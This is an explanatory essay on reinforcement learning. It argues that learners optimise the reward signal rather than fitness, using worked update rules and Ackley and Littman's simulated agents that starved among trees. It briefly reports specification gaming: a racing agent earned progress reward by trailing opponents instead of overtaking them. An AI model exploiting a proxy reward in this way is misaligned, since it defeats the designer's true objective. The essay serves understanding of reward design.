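# Reward signals and fitness: why a reinforcement learner optimises the signal it is given

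## Outcomes, reward signals and fitness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. As the program acts, it receives numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour followed by high rewards becomes more frequent. High rewards need not correspond to good outcomes. In a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991, some agents inherited a reward function that scored being near trees as good, because trees hid them from predators. Christian (2020) recounts in *The Alignment Problem* that these agents became so good at staying among the trees that they never left, ran out of food and starved.

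### The basic terms

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), a paper on the evolutionary origin of reward, describes a toy world that is enough to define the terms in this section. The world is a six-by-six grid with walls that have gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water. A simulated creature can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one time step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a one-in-ten chance of returning on each later step. The creature cannot eat while it is thirsty.

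The **agent** is the part that learns and chooses. The **environment** is everything the agent interacts with, including the grid, the food and even the creature's own hunger. A **state** is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action, here two coordinates plus whether the creature is hungry and whether it is thirsty. An **action** is one of the six things the agent can do. The **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, for instance "if thirsty, head for the water; otherwise head for the food and eat". A policy may include chance, and the agents in this experiment sometimes took a random action to keep exploring.

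The **reward signal** is the number the agent receives at each time step, such as 1 when the creature is not hungry and 0 when it is. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and somebody or something has to choose it. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions in this one world.

An agent that counted only the next number would have no reason to cross the grid for a meal. Most algorithms therefore aim at the **discounted return**, a sum over future rewards in which later ones weigh less:

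G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, as in this experiment, a reward of 1 on the hundredth step adds about 0.37 to the return, but if γ were 0.5 it would add almost nothing.

A **value function** is a learned prediction of the return. The square next to the food and the far corner of the grid may both give zero reward, but the square next to the food has a higher value because the agent can reach the food sooner from there. The agent in the grid world stores its predictions in a table of 864 entries, one for each state-action pair, and usually picks the action with the highest entry for its current state. The entries all start near zero and change according to the rewards the agent receives.

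**Fitness** is how well the agent does by the standard that selected it. For animals, that standard is roughly survival and offspring. In the grid world, the experimenters keep a separate tally, adding one for every time step on which the creature is not hungry, over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent never receives this tally. It can receive a reward signal that follows the same rule, but the match is still imperfect because the agent discounts later rewards, while the tally counts every step equally. A meal a hundred steps away counts in full towards fitness but for about a third of that in the agent's return. For a system that people build, the counterpart of fitness is the **true objective**, which is what the designer wants achieved.

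### Event, signal and fitness

People ordinarily use "reward" for several things at once. When a rat presses a lever and eats a pellet, the eating is an event in the world. It triggers activity in the rat's brain that strengthens whatever the rat has just been doing, and this activity is the reward signal. The pellet also nourishes the rat and slightly improves its chances of living to breed, which is the event's contribution to fitness. In a healthy animal in a familiar place, the three mostly go together, so people rarely need to separate them.

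Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish the rewarding event from the signal. In their 2010 article *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and says that neurons in the brain produce reward signals. They add that "reward signals" would be a better name for what reinforcement learning calls rewards.

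There is plenty of evidence that outcomes, reward signals and fitness can vary separately. The same food produces a different signal in a sated animal than in a hungry one. Animals that lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which produces a reward signal without any food. They will also eagerly eat food that has no apparent effect on any bodily need. In the grid world, by contrast, an action can matter for fitness without producing a reward signal. Drinking adds nothing directly to fitness, but a creature that never drinks soon cannot eat. If the reward function rewards only not being hungry, it gives no signal when the creature drinks, and the agent has to learn the importance of water through its value function.

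Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, whose power evolution has built in, from secondary rewards, which acquire their power by predicting primary ones. The taste of food is a primary reward, and the click of a food dispenser can become a secondary one. In a reinforcement learner, the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward. Findings reviewed by Singh and colleagues suggest that built-in rewards are not limited to bodily needs. Monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any external reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space rather than eat. Children explore very soon after birth, too early to have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also stays rewarding when no food follows, whereas a secondary reward would lose its power. The most likely explanation is that evolution made exploring a primary reward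 because it increased fitness over many generations, whether or not it benefits an individual animal on a particular occasion.

The broader term **evaluation function** covers any mechanism, inherited, programmed or learned, that turns what an agent observes into a judgement of how good its situation is. The broader term is useful because real designs do not always separate primary from secondary reward. For example, Singh and colleagues classify Ackley and Littman's system as evolving secondary reward directly.

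### A critic inside the organism

Textbooks usually draw reinforcement learning as two boxes, an agent that sends actions and an environment that sends back states and rewards. A component called the critic, inside the environment box, produces the rewards. This placement is harmless for a chess program, since the rules of chess decide who has won, but misleading for an animal, because its environment doesn't supply numerical rewards.

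The 2009 paper redraws the picture, adapting a diagram that Barto, Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez had drawn in 2004. It splits the environment into an external and an internal part. A larger box labelled "organism" then encloses the agent together with the internal environment, and the critic sits in the internal environment. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The external environment produces sensations, such as the smell and taste of food.
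2. The internal environment, which is the rest of the animal's body and brain, turns the sensations into a state. The critic, a part of it, issues a reward signal.
3. The agent, now only the learning and deciding part of the animal, receives both and makes a decision.
4. The internal environment carries out the decision, for instance through muscles, and the resulting action changes the external environment.

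By convention, whatever the agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment. This includes the critic, even though it is part of the animal's own brain. A rat that can choose to walk to the lever still cannot choose to find hunger rewarding.

On this picture all reward signals are internal, including those for food, and "external reward" can only mean that the triggering event happened outside. The critic also becomes a part of the organism like any other, with a history and possibly with defects. If it scores a harmful situation highly, the high score is what the learner works with. (A different component, the "adaptive critic", appears in many algorithms. That is the learned value function, and it belongs inside the agent.)

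The redrawing changes none of the mathematics, as the later article points out.

### Why the theory is silent about the source of reward

A reinforcement learning problem formally consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The theorems take the reward function as a given part of the problem. Q-learning, the algorithm in the grid world, converges on the best possible value table if it has enough experience and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. The proof works for any reward function with bounded values, whether it rewards the creature for eating or for starving.

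Singh and colleagues describe reinforcement learning theory as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", which they consider both a strength and a weakness. The strength is that one framework can cover animals that eat to restore a bodily balance and animals that press a lever for brain stimulation or an addictive drug. The weakness is that the framework leaves open what makes a reward function good. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) still lists the origin of rewards among the things that reinforcement learning does not explain. The paper attributes rewards in artificial systems to engineers' design decisions and those in biological systems to evolution.

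*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) makes the same distinction for artificial systems, separating the problem of optimising a given signal from that of obtaining a suitable one. Its examples show how much human judgement goes into the second problem. Even in Go, where the reward is simply +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the programmers had to adopt a scoring rule that a computer could apply, because players' rule sets differ on a few rare final positions. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's engineers combined many in-game signals, using weights that expert players helped to set. When they rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's designers at first rewarded their racing agent for the game Gran Turismo for its progress around the track. The agent learned to follow any opponent that was fast enough, which earned plenty of progress without the risk of a collision,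 so the designers had to add a reward for overtaking.

The Dota and Gran Turismo signals are **proxy rewards**, which stand in for the true objective, winning, and may differ from it. The Dota comparison also shows why competent engineers use proxies even when they can measure the true objective.

A more recent proposal is to take rewards from the world itself. The preprint "The Era of Experience", quoted in the essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that agents with rich connections to the world will have plenty of "grounded signals" on which to base a reward. This may well be true, but someone still has to choose which of the world's many measurable quantities to base the reward on.

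### Two nested searches

A complete account of a learning creature therefore involves two searches, one running inside the other. A slow search, by evolution or a designer, picks the evaluation function. A fast search, by learning, picks the behaviour that scores well on it. The 2010 article puts the relation into a formula:

r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

The formula is easiest to read as a procedure. An agent is given a candidate reward function r and learns for a whole lifetime in a world drawn at random from those it may face. The fitness function F scores the history h of everything that happens. The E stands for the average of these scores over many worlds. The **optimal reward function**, r\*, is the candidate with the highest average. The formula does not depend on how the search proceeds. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues had a computer work through 54,000 candidates.

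Fitness appears only in the slow search. The fast search, the learning inside each lifetime, runs on r alone.

The two searches are also suited to different facts. Singh and colleagues expect the reward function to capture what is common to all the worlds an agent might face, and the value function to capture the details of its current world. In the grid worlds, thirst always prevents eating, so the slow search can build that fact into the reward function. The water may be in a different corner each lifetime, so the agent has to learn where it is.

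A fast search is useful even when a slow one works on the real standard, because the slow one gets so little information. Ackley told Kevin Kelly, the author of *Out of Control*, that he had looked for the least informative teacher possible and had settled on death. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on systems with several levels of optimisation, compares this to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information for millions or billions of decisions. Reward, the inner signal in the essay's terms, arrives at every step and so allows much faster learning than the slow but true outer signal, but it may point the wrong way.

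Engineers have built this arrangement deliberately. The same essay describes DeepMind's agents that played capture-the-flag in the game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, a second process compared the 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones and their internal rewards. OpenAI's *Evolved Policy Gradients* does something similar with the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. An outer loop supplies a loss function, an inner loop trains an agent from scratch with it, and the outer loop then adjusts the function according to how well the trained agent did.

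Evolution's slow search for reward functions may never finish. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. Evolution moves reward functions towards this condition, but each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also changing. Behaviour that was fit a hundred generations ago may no longer be fit, so the reward function has no fixed point to settle on. The division between evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime may also not be sharp. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that variation and selection could run inside a single brain and act even on its reward functions, though they concede that the mechanisms remain hypothetical.

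### The claim, and two senses of "optimises"

Learning moves a reinforcement learner's behaviour towards whatever raises its reward signal. Fitness, or the designer's true objective, affects what the agent learns only to the extent that the signal reflects it. Where the signal and fitness differ, further learning can therefore make the agent worse off.

The word "can" matters because disagreement between signal and fitness does no harm while the agent is too unskilled to exploit it, and some disagreements are harmless at any level of skill. Littman drew much the same lesson from the tree-dwellers, telling Christian that what counts is the interaction between a reward function and the behaviour it produces. The claim is therefore about both the quality of the signal and the agent's **competence**, which is how reliably it obtains what its evaluation function favours.

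"Optimises" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the learning algorithm or the policy it trains. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on how AI systems acquire their abilities, illustrates the two with an AI that plays Pac-Man. The policy takes in pixels and outputs moves, and the learning algorithm edits the policy in ways that tend to improve it. The essay calls the learning algorithm "outer" and the policy "inner", but in the nested searches above, learning is the inner search and the policy is what it produces. "Training optimises the reward signal" means that the edits tend to push the score up, whereas "the trained agent optimises reward" means that the policy itself aims at reward when it chooses a move.

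The claim above depends only on the statement about training. Whether trained agents pursue reward is a separate question. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, but a rat pressing a lever is trying to get a pellet. Similarly, a Pac-Man policy could reach a very high score without representing the score.

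## How the learning update follows the signal and never sees fitness

A learning algorithm changes a policy through an update rule, a formula applied after each action or at the end of each episode. Anything outside the formula can influence learning only by changing a quantity in it. Q-learning adjusts predictions of reward, and REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. Ackley and Littman's agents took their signal from an inherited evaluation function. These are different ways to learn, but fitness appears in none of the three formulas.

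### Q-learning

Each entry Q(s, a) in the grid-world creature's table predicts the discounted return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After every step the program changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. Here r is the reward the creature has just received, s′ is its new state, and γ is the discount factor. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action a′ it could take in that new state. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the new estimate in the square brackets.

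Suppose the creature's reward function gives 1 when it is not hungry and 0 otherwise. If it drinks while hungry and thirsty, the reward is 0 because it is still hungry. Suppose the table entry for drinking was 0.2 and the best entry in the new state, where it is no longer thirsty, is 0.5. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the new entry for drinking is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.495), or about 0.23. The entry rises without any reward because drinking led to a state with higher predictions, which came from earlier rewards for eating. Apart from the starting values, whose influence fades, everything in the table comes from r.

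Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning converges. The proof's main requirement is that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. This is hard to meet for a creature that can die, because one action may kill it before it has tried the others.

The fitness scores that Singh and colleagues used to compare reward functions do not affect these updates, because their program computed each score only after a lifetime of learning was over.

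### REINFORCE

Policy gradient methods do without the table and adjust the numbers inside the policy itself. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic family of such rules and named it REINFORCE. The policy is a neural network whose weights determine the probability of each possible output, and the network picks its output by chance according to those probabilities. When the reward arrives, each weight w changes by

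Δw = α · (r − b) · e

Here α is again a learning rate and r the reward. The baseline b is a standard of comparison, often a running average of recent rewards. The last factor, e, is the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen output's probability with respect to w. Its sign gives the direction to move this weight to make the same output more likely next time, and its size shows how much difference the weight makes.

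Suppose a single unit outputs 1 for "go" with probability p and 0 for "stay" otherwise. For the usual S-shaped unit, e is (y − p) · x, where y is the output and x the input. If p is 0.6, x is 1 and the unit outputs 1, e is 0.4. With α at 0.1, a baseline of 0 and a reward of 1, the weight rises by 0.04 and "go" becomes more likely. If the baseline is 0.5 and the reward only 0.2, the weight falls by 0.012 and "go" becomes less likely, because the reward, though positive, was below the usual level.

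A single update may point in the wrong direction because the action and the reward are both partly random, but Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. If all weights have the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The proof assumes that the statistics of the task stay fixed, but it holds whatever r measures.

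A designer can give either algorithm a measure of fitness as its reward. Learning then follows fitness, but only because the reward signal now measures it.

### The rule in Ackley and Littman's agents

Each agent in the 1991 simulation had two neural networks. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that the evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was, and the action network chose a move. An agent inherited starting weights for both networks, but during its life learning changed only the action network's weights.

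The original publication gave few of the settings and no code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had to fill in the gaps when they rebuilt the simulation. In their version both networks receive 28 numbers. Twenty-four describe how near the closest object of each of six types is in each of four directions. The others are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant. The reinforcement is the change in evaluation:

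r = E(now) − E(before)

One round of learning runs as follows:

1. The agent observes its new situation, and the evaluation network computes E(now).
2. The program subtracts E(before), the evaluation from the previous time step.
3. If the result is positive, the program makes the last action more likely in the situation where the agent took it. If the result is negative, it makes that action less likely.
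4. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

For the third step, the agents used complementary reinforcement back-propagation, a procedure Ackley and Littman describe in *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning*. The action network outputs a string of random bits, and two bits are enough to encode four directions. After a reward, the program treats those bits as the correct answer and trains the network towards them. A punishment indicates only that the answer was wrong, so the program trains the network towards the opposite bits. If the agent moves in the direction coded 01 and its evaluation falls, the target becomes 10. Ackley and Littman found it important to learn more slowly from punishment than from reward, and in their tests they set the learning rate for punishment at a tenth of the rate for reward.

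The program also rehearses each adjustment, repeating it after a reward until the network produces the same output again, and after a punishment until it produces a different one. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo cap this at 20 repetitions. Their update is close to Williams's rule, except that it uses only the sign of r.

Energy and health can enter the update only through E. Mitchell and Forrest point out that the 1991 program had no explicit fitness function. Agents with enough energy could reproduce, agents that ran out of energy or met a predator died, and fitness was the result.

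The learning rule in the 2026 paper uses only the change in evaluation. The paper's formal description of the task could suggest otherwise, because it gives agents a constant positive reward for each time step they remain alive and describes them as maximising expected survival. The agents learned to increase E, and the experimenters measured their survival.

### One step with numbers

Suppose an agent moves from a meadow, which its evaluation function scores at 0.3, to a tree, which scores 0.8. Meanwhile its energy falls from 5 to 4. The reinforcement is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the program strengthens the move.

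If the action network is reduced to a single unit with one weight and an input of 1, and the initial probability of moving to the tree is 0.5, one update at the 2026 paper's learning rate of 0.05 raises that probability to about 0.506. Rehearsal can raise it further, to about 0.61 if all 20 repetitions are needed. This version ignores the size of r, so an improvement of 0.01 in the evaluation would have had the same effect.

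The lost energy has made no difference so far. Now suppose that the evaluation function adds k points for each unit of energy to its score for the place:

| Points per unit of energy (k) | E in the meadow | E in the tree | Reinforcement | Effect on the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | strengthened |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | +0.4 | strengthened |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | −0.1 | weakened |

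The reinforcement is 0.5 − k, where k is the weight the evaluation network gives to a unit of energy, so the agent learns to avoid the move only if k is greater than 0.5. Both networks receive the energy level as an input, and the policy can use it to behave differently when energy is low. But if the evaluation network gives energy no weight, losing energy never counts against an action.

The learning algorithm also cannot determine what k should be. The right value for survival depends on how common predators are, how far away the food is and how close the agent is to starving. A unit of energy matters much more to an agent with 5 units than to one with 100. An inherited evaluation function may reflect such facts, but the update rule uses its scores whether or not it does.

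### Climbing to the nearest peak

Over a longer walk, the changes in evaluation cancel in a convenient way. Write E₀ for the evaluation at the start and E₁, E₂ and so on for the later steps, up to E_T at the end:

(E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + … + (E_T − E_{T−1}) = E_T − E₀

Every intermediate evaluation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain in what is called a telescoping sum. The total therefore depends on where the agent ends up, not on its route. An agent that walks from the meadow to the tree and back collects +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero.

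Ackley and Littman's rule judges each move by its own immediate change in evaluation, not by the total change that follows, so the agent does not search for the place with the highest evaluation. Suppose there is a patch of food on the far side of the meadow, with an evaluation of 0.95. Going there from the tree changes the evaluation by −0.5 on entering the meadow and then by +0.65 on reaching the food. The whole trip gains 0.15, but the program makes the first move less likely before the agent can make the second. The agent therefore climbs to the nearest peak, a place where every available move lowers the evaluation, and tends to stay there. It may still wander off by chance, but each time it does, the program makes leaving less likely.

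Q-learning could get past this obstacle with the same signal, because its estimate for leaving the tree includes what comes next. With γ at 0.99, that estimate settles at −0.5 + 0.99 × 0.65, or about +0.14, and the agent goes to the food. With γ at 0.5, it is about −0.18 and the agent stays. Getting stuck is thus a result of learning only from immediate changes, not of the telescoping sum. But even a learner that looks ahead will end up in the wrong place if that place has the highest evaluation.

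A peak can also disappear if the evaluation function gives weight to energy. An agent that grows hungrier in its tree then gets a slightly lower evaluation each time, so the program makes the agent less likely to repeat what it has been doing, which here means staying put. If energy has no weight, hunger does not weaken the tendency to stay.

Gains and losses cancel exactly only when the algorithm uses the raw differences. A gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5 do not cancel if the algorithm keeps only the signs of the differences, or learns faster from reward than from punishment. If the learning rate for punishment were one-tenth of the rate for reward, an agent going back and forth between meadow and tree would learn to approach the tree much faster than it learned not to leave.

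### A value function that experience never corrects

Many reinforcement learners combine a policy with a learned value function. These are called **actor-critic** methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function V. (This is the adaptive critic, not the component that issues rewards.) After each step the program computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

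V(s) is the critic's prediction before the step. The reward plus the discounted value of the new state is a better-informed estimate of the same quantity, because it includes the reward actually received. A positive δ means the step went better than predicted. The program uses δ to strengthen or weaken the last action and to correct the critic by adding β · δ to V(s), where β is the critic's learning rate.

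If the primary reward r is always 0 and γ is 1, the error becomes V(s′) − V(s). Ackley and Littman's agents use this formula, with E in place of V. Their evaluation function therefore serves as a value function, which is why Singh and colleagues count it as secondary reward. But the agents use the error only to change their actions, never to correct E, so an evaluation function that is bad at birth stays just as bad throughout the agent's life.

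The result in the meadow and tree example changes if the actor-critic agent also receives a primary reward equal to its change in energy. Suppose the initial values are still 0.3 for the meadow and 0.8 for the tree, γ is still 1, and β is 0.1. Moving to the tree now produces an error of −1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.5, so the program makes the move less likely and lowers the meadow's value to 0.25. If the agent then stays in the tree and loses one unit of energy per step, each step produces an error of −1 and lowers the tree's value by 0.1. After six steps the tree's value is 0.2, which is below the meadow's. By then the agent has lost seven units of energy, so it must start with more than the 5 units in the earlier example to learn this.

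Allowing E to learn would not have given the 1991 agents this ability. With a primary reward of 0 everywhere, E could learn only that no state leads to more reward than any other. The corrections would pull the evaluations of neighbouring states together until they were all equal, leaving the agents with no signal. Keeping E fixed preserves whatever selection has put into it, including mistakes.

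An ordinary critic's value estimates are only as good a guide to fitness as the reward that corrects them. In the example, that reward happened to track energy. If the primary reward had been for sitting in trees, the same corrections would have raised the tree's value, and experience would have made the agent more confident in a harmful preference.

### How fitness can still influence learning

Fitness can strongly influence what an agent learns without appearing in the update rule, most directly through the design of the evaluator. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can make an animal's behaviour more adaptive only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its reproductive fitness. They give the example of pain, which tends to make an animal avoid many of the things that injure it. Selection can build such an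 evaluator over generations. In the simulation in Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each agent inherits its parent's reward function with random mutations, then learns from those rewards throughout its life. Agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children, so reward functions that lead to this behaviour can spread.

A designer can do the same job for artificial systems. Bailey notes in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that when the goal can be stated explicitly, the distance between the learned behaviour and the goal can serve as a signal for improving the reward function.

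How well an agent survives also affects which situations it learns about and how much it learns. An agent that eats well lives longer and makes more updates, and one that stays in a tree gets no practice at finding food. But whether an update strengthens or weakens a particular action still depends on the signal.

The remaining way fitness can have an effect is through death. An agent learns nothing from dying, but it can have no more offspring, and this changes which evaluation functions the next generation inherits.

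### Why a single life gives no lesson from death

The update for an action depends on the evaluation of the situation that follows. When a move kills the agent, there is no next observation from which to compute E(now), so that move is the only action in the agent's life that produces no update.

Adding a final punishment would not help this agent, because its action network will never choose another move. It would not help the agent's descendants either, because they do not inherit what it learned. Mitchell and Forrest explain that learning does not alter an agent's genome, and that offspring inherit the genome's starting weights for the action network.

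An agent can learn from danger that it survives. In the 2026 version, a carnivore's attack removes a tenth of an agent's full health, so a healthy agent survives nine attacks and dies at the tenth. After each of the nine, the agent evaluates its state and updates again. If the evaluation function, E, gives enough weight to health, the agent can learn to keep away from carnivores. Starvation allows even more updates before death, since a move uses only 0.3 of a maximum 100 units of energy. But the agent learns from these losses only through E, so if E ignores energy, the agent can slowly starve without any of its updates reflecting the lost energy.

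### What changes with many episodes

Most artificial reinforcement learners are in a better position. When a game-playing program loses its last life, the episode ends, but the program keeps its table or weights and starts again. It can also update them for the fatal move. By convention, the value after an episode ends is 0, so the Q-learning formula combines only the old entry and the final reward.

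Suppose the reward is 1 for each step survived and 0 for the step on which the agent dies. With γ at 0.99, an endless life is worth 100. If the entry for a fatal action starts at 50 and α is 0.1, one death reduces it to 45 and ten deaths reduce it to about 17. Other actions keep their high values, so the agent comes to prefer them. It learns to avoid death because dying early means losing reward, but it needs several deaths to learn this. Such a learner can in principle meet Watkins and Dayan's condition that it try every action in every state over and over, but an animal cannot.

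REINFORCE can reach a similar result more crudely. In the version for whole episodes, the program waits until the episode ends and gives every action the same credit. If a typical run earns 50 points and this one ended in death after earning 10, all its actions become less likely, including the harmless ones. The harmless actions recover only over many runs, as they also occur in runs that go well.

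Whether an early end is a loss depends on the reward function, though. Designers sometimes give −1 for every step to encourage an agent to reach a goal quickly. If the agent hasn't yet found the goal, wandering for another 100 steps gives a discounted return of about −63. A fatal accident on the next step gives −1, unless the designer has added a penalty for it. Without that penalty, more training will make the agent more likely to have fatal accidents.

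Ackley and Littman's signal would also need an addition before an agent could learn over repeated lives to stay alive. An agent that goes from the meadow to the tree and starves there collects a total of 0.5, the same as one that stays in the tree and lives. The programmer would have to assign an evaluation to being dead. If that evaluation were 0, dying in the tree would produce a change of −0.8, and the program could weaken the action that came before it.

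## What selection corrects in an inherited evaluation function, and what it misses

An agent in Ackley and Littman's simulation could not correct its evaluation function while it lived. Only selection could correct harmful functions, as agents that had them tended to leave fewer offspring to inherit them. Over millions of steps, selection produced functions that were broadly right. Most successful agents valued food and disliked predators, but some odd and even fatal preferences survived.

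### The world and its agents

Ackley showed a video of the simulation at an artificial life conference in 1990, and he and Littman later described it in a book chapter, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). The world was a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees in which an agent could hide. An agent could see nearby objects and sense its own health and energy. It could act only by stepping to one of the four neighbouring squares, and whether it ate, hid or died depended on where it stepped.

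In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's 2026 reimplementation, the world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Agents see four squares in each direction and carnivores see six, so a carnivore can notice an agent before the agent notices it. Carnivores cannot see an agent in a tree. An agent with a full store of energy can make about 333 moves without eating, and a single plant refills the store. Reproduction requires 60 of the store's 100 units and uses 50, so one plant gives an agent enough energy for one offspring.

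In the original, an agent with enough energy could clone its genome with random mutations, and two agents close to each other could also mix their genomes. Because the genome covered both networks, selection could favour evaluation functions from which agents learned useful behaviour, or it could favour useful behaviour present at birth.

Ackley and Littman started with randomly generated agents and ran the world for seven million steps. According to *Out of Control*, successful individuals lived for 25,000 steps, so the run was long enough for 280 such lifetimes in succession.

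### Learning with and without evolution

Ackley and Littman also ran populations with only learning or only evolution to separate the effects of the two, and measured how long each population took to die out. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

The original chapter gave no margins of error or statistical tests for this comparison. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo supplied both. They ran 4,000 trials of each strategy and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps. "Survival" in their results means the time until the last agent in a trial died.

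| Agents with neural networks, and baseline | Mean survival in steps | Trials that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The margin of error on each mean is at most about 15 steps, so the 2026 results confirm the original ranking of the three main strategies. Adding evolution to learning gives a real but small advantage of about 6 per cent. The cap probably makes this advantage look smaller than it is, since more of the trials with both processes were still running when the program stopped them.

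The poor result for evolution alone is harder to interpret. These populations died out sooner than agents that moved at random and agents whose random networks never changed. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain this, but the most likely reason is that the runs were short. Selection needs many generations to improve on random networks, and meanwhile agents that cannot learn keep the behaviour they inherit. The long-term effects that Ackley and Littman described appeared after more than three million steps, which is 1,500 times the length of a capped trial. The new results therefore show how much learning helps an unadapted population, but they provide little evidence about what prolonged selection does to an evaluation function.

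Learning alone could help this much, even though selection had not shaped these agents' evaluation functions, because a population survives as long as its last member does. If the agents' functions vary, a few will favour food or safety by luck, and learning will make those agents much better at obtaining it. Their success can keep the trial going even if learning harms many of the others.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. These populations lasted 1,277 steps on average with both evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone, which was still longer than the neural agents lasted with both. In runs this short, whether the agents used rules or neural networks mattered more than whether the population evolved.

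### Food to the north

In *The Alignment Problem*, Littman recalls that some agents learned to approach food to their north but not food to their south. He described such gaps as "weird holes" in the reward function.

A gap like this may arise from the reimplementation's network design, which gives plants in each of the four directions a separate input with its own weight in the evaluation network. When an agent steps towards a plant it can see, the input for that direction rises by about 0.17. If the weight for northern plants is positive, a step towards one improves the evaluation and the agent learns to repeat it, but if the weight for southern plants is zero, a step towards one earns no reward. The network has no general representation of food, so selection has to produce a positive weight for each direction separately.

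Selection also only weakly favours correcting the remaining errors. An agent whose evaluation function is missing one direction walks past some meals and finds others. It loses some time but may have as many offspring as its neighbours.

Littman and Ackley tried filling the holes, and the agents then "ate themselves to death". The book does not explain how. Eating too much may have been directly harmful, or the agents may have eaten all the plants around them and then starved. In the 2026 version only the second could happen, because an agent's energy is capped at 100.

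*Out of Control* has a similar story, possibly about the same experiment. Ackley noticed that his evolved creatures were neglecting a couple of resources, so he edited their genes to make them use those resources. The edited individuals did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley thought they were too small to last more than 300 generations. The two stories could describe the same edit, since food to the south would count as a neglected resource and exhausted food supplies would explain the small populations. But Kelly mentions neither directions nor overeating, and the edited individuals he describes flourished while Littman's died, so these may well have been two different interventions.

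If Littman remembers correctly, at least some of the holes in the evaluation function were not simply errors. An agent that ignored a quarter of the food had a smaller appetite, which apparently suited its world. Selection had acted only on whole agents, so nobody could tell from a single weight whether correcting it would help.

### Why tree senility survived

The agents that starved among the trees are a different case, because nobody had edited the preference that kept them there. Ackley called the condition "tree senility". Early in life the agents were not yet very good at staying near the trees, so they found food as well as shelter. According to *The Alignment Problem*, the condition always set in after they had reached reproductive age, so they could already have passed the preference on to offspring.

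A small calculation shows how such a preference can spread. Suppose that half of the agents with no special liking for trees survive long enough to breed, and that each survivor has three offspring over a long life, for an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 offspring per agent born. Suppose also that 80 per cent of tree-loving agents survive to breed, but that these survivors all starve after having two offspring each, for an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The ratio of tree-lovers to other agents then grows by a factor of 1.6/1.5 each generation. After 20 generations it is about 3.6 times its starting value, even though every tree-lover that survives to breed still starves.

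The result depends on how many offspring starvation prevents. If the agents without the preference for trees had four offspring each, their average would be 2.0, and the preference would die out instead. Selection therefore acts against harm late in life, but only in proportion to the number of offspring that harm prevents.

*The Alignment Problem* claims that evolution never selected against tree senility, which seems a little too strong. Mitchell and Forrest describe no upper age for breeding. Any agent with enough energy could reproduce, so an old agent that starved presumably lost the chance to have more offspring. Selection against the condition was probably weak rather than absent, and weaker still if predators killed most agents before they were old enough to be at risk.

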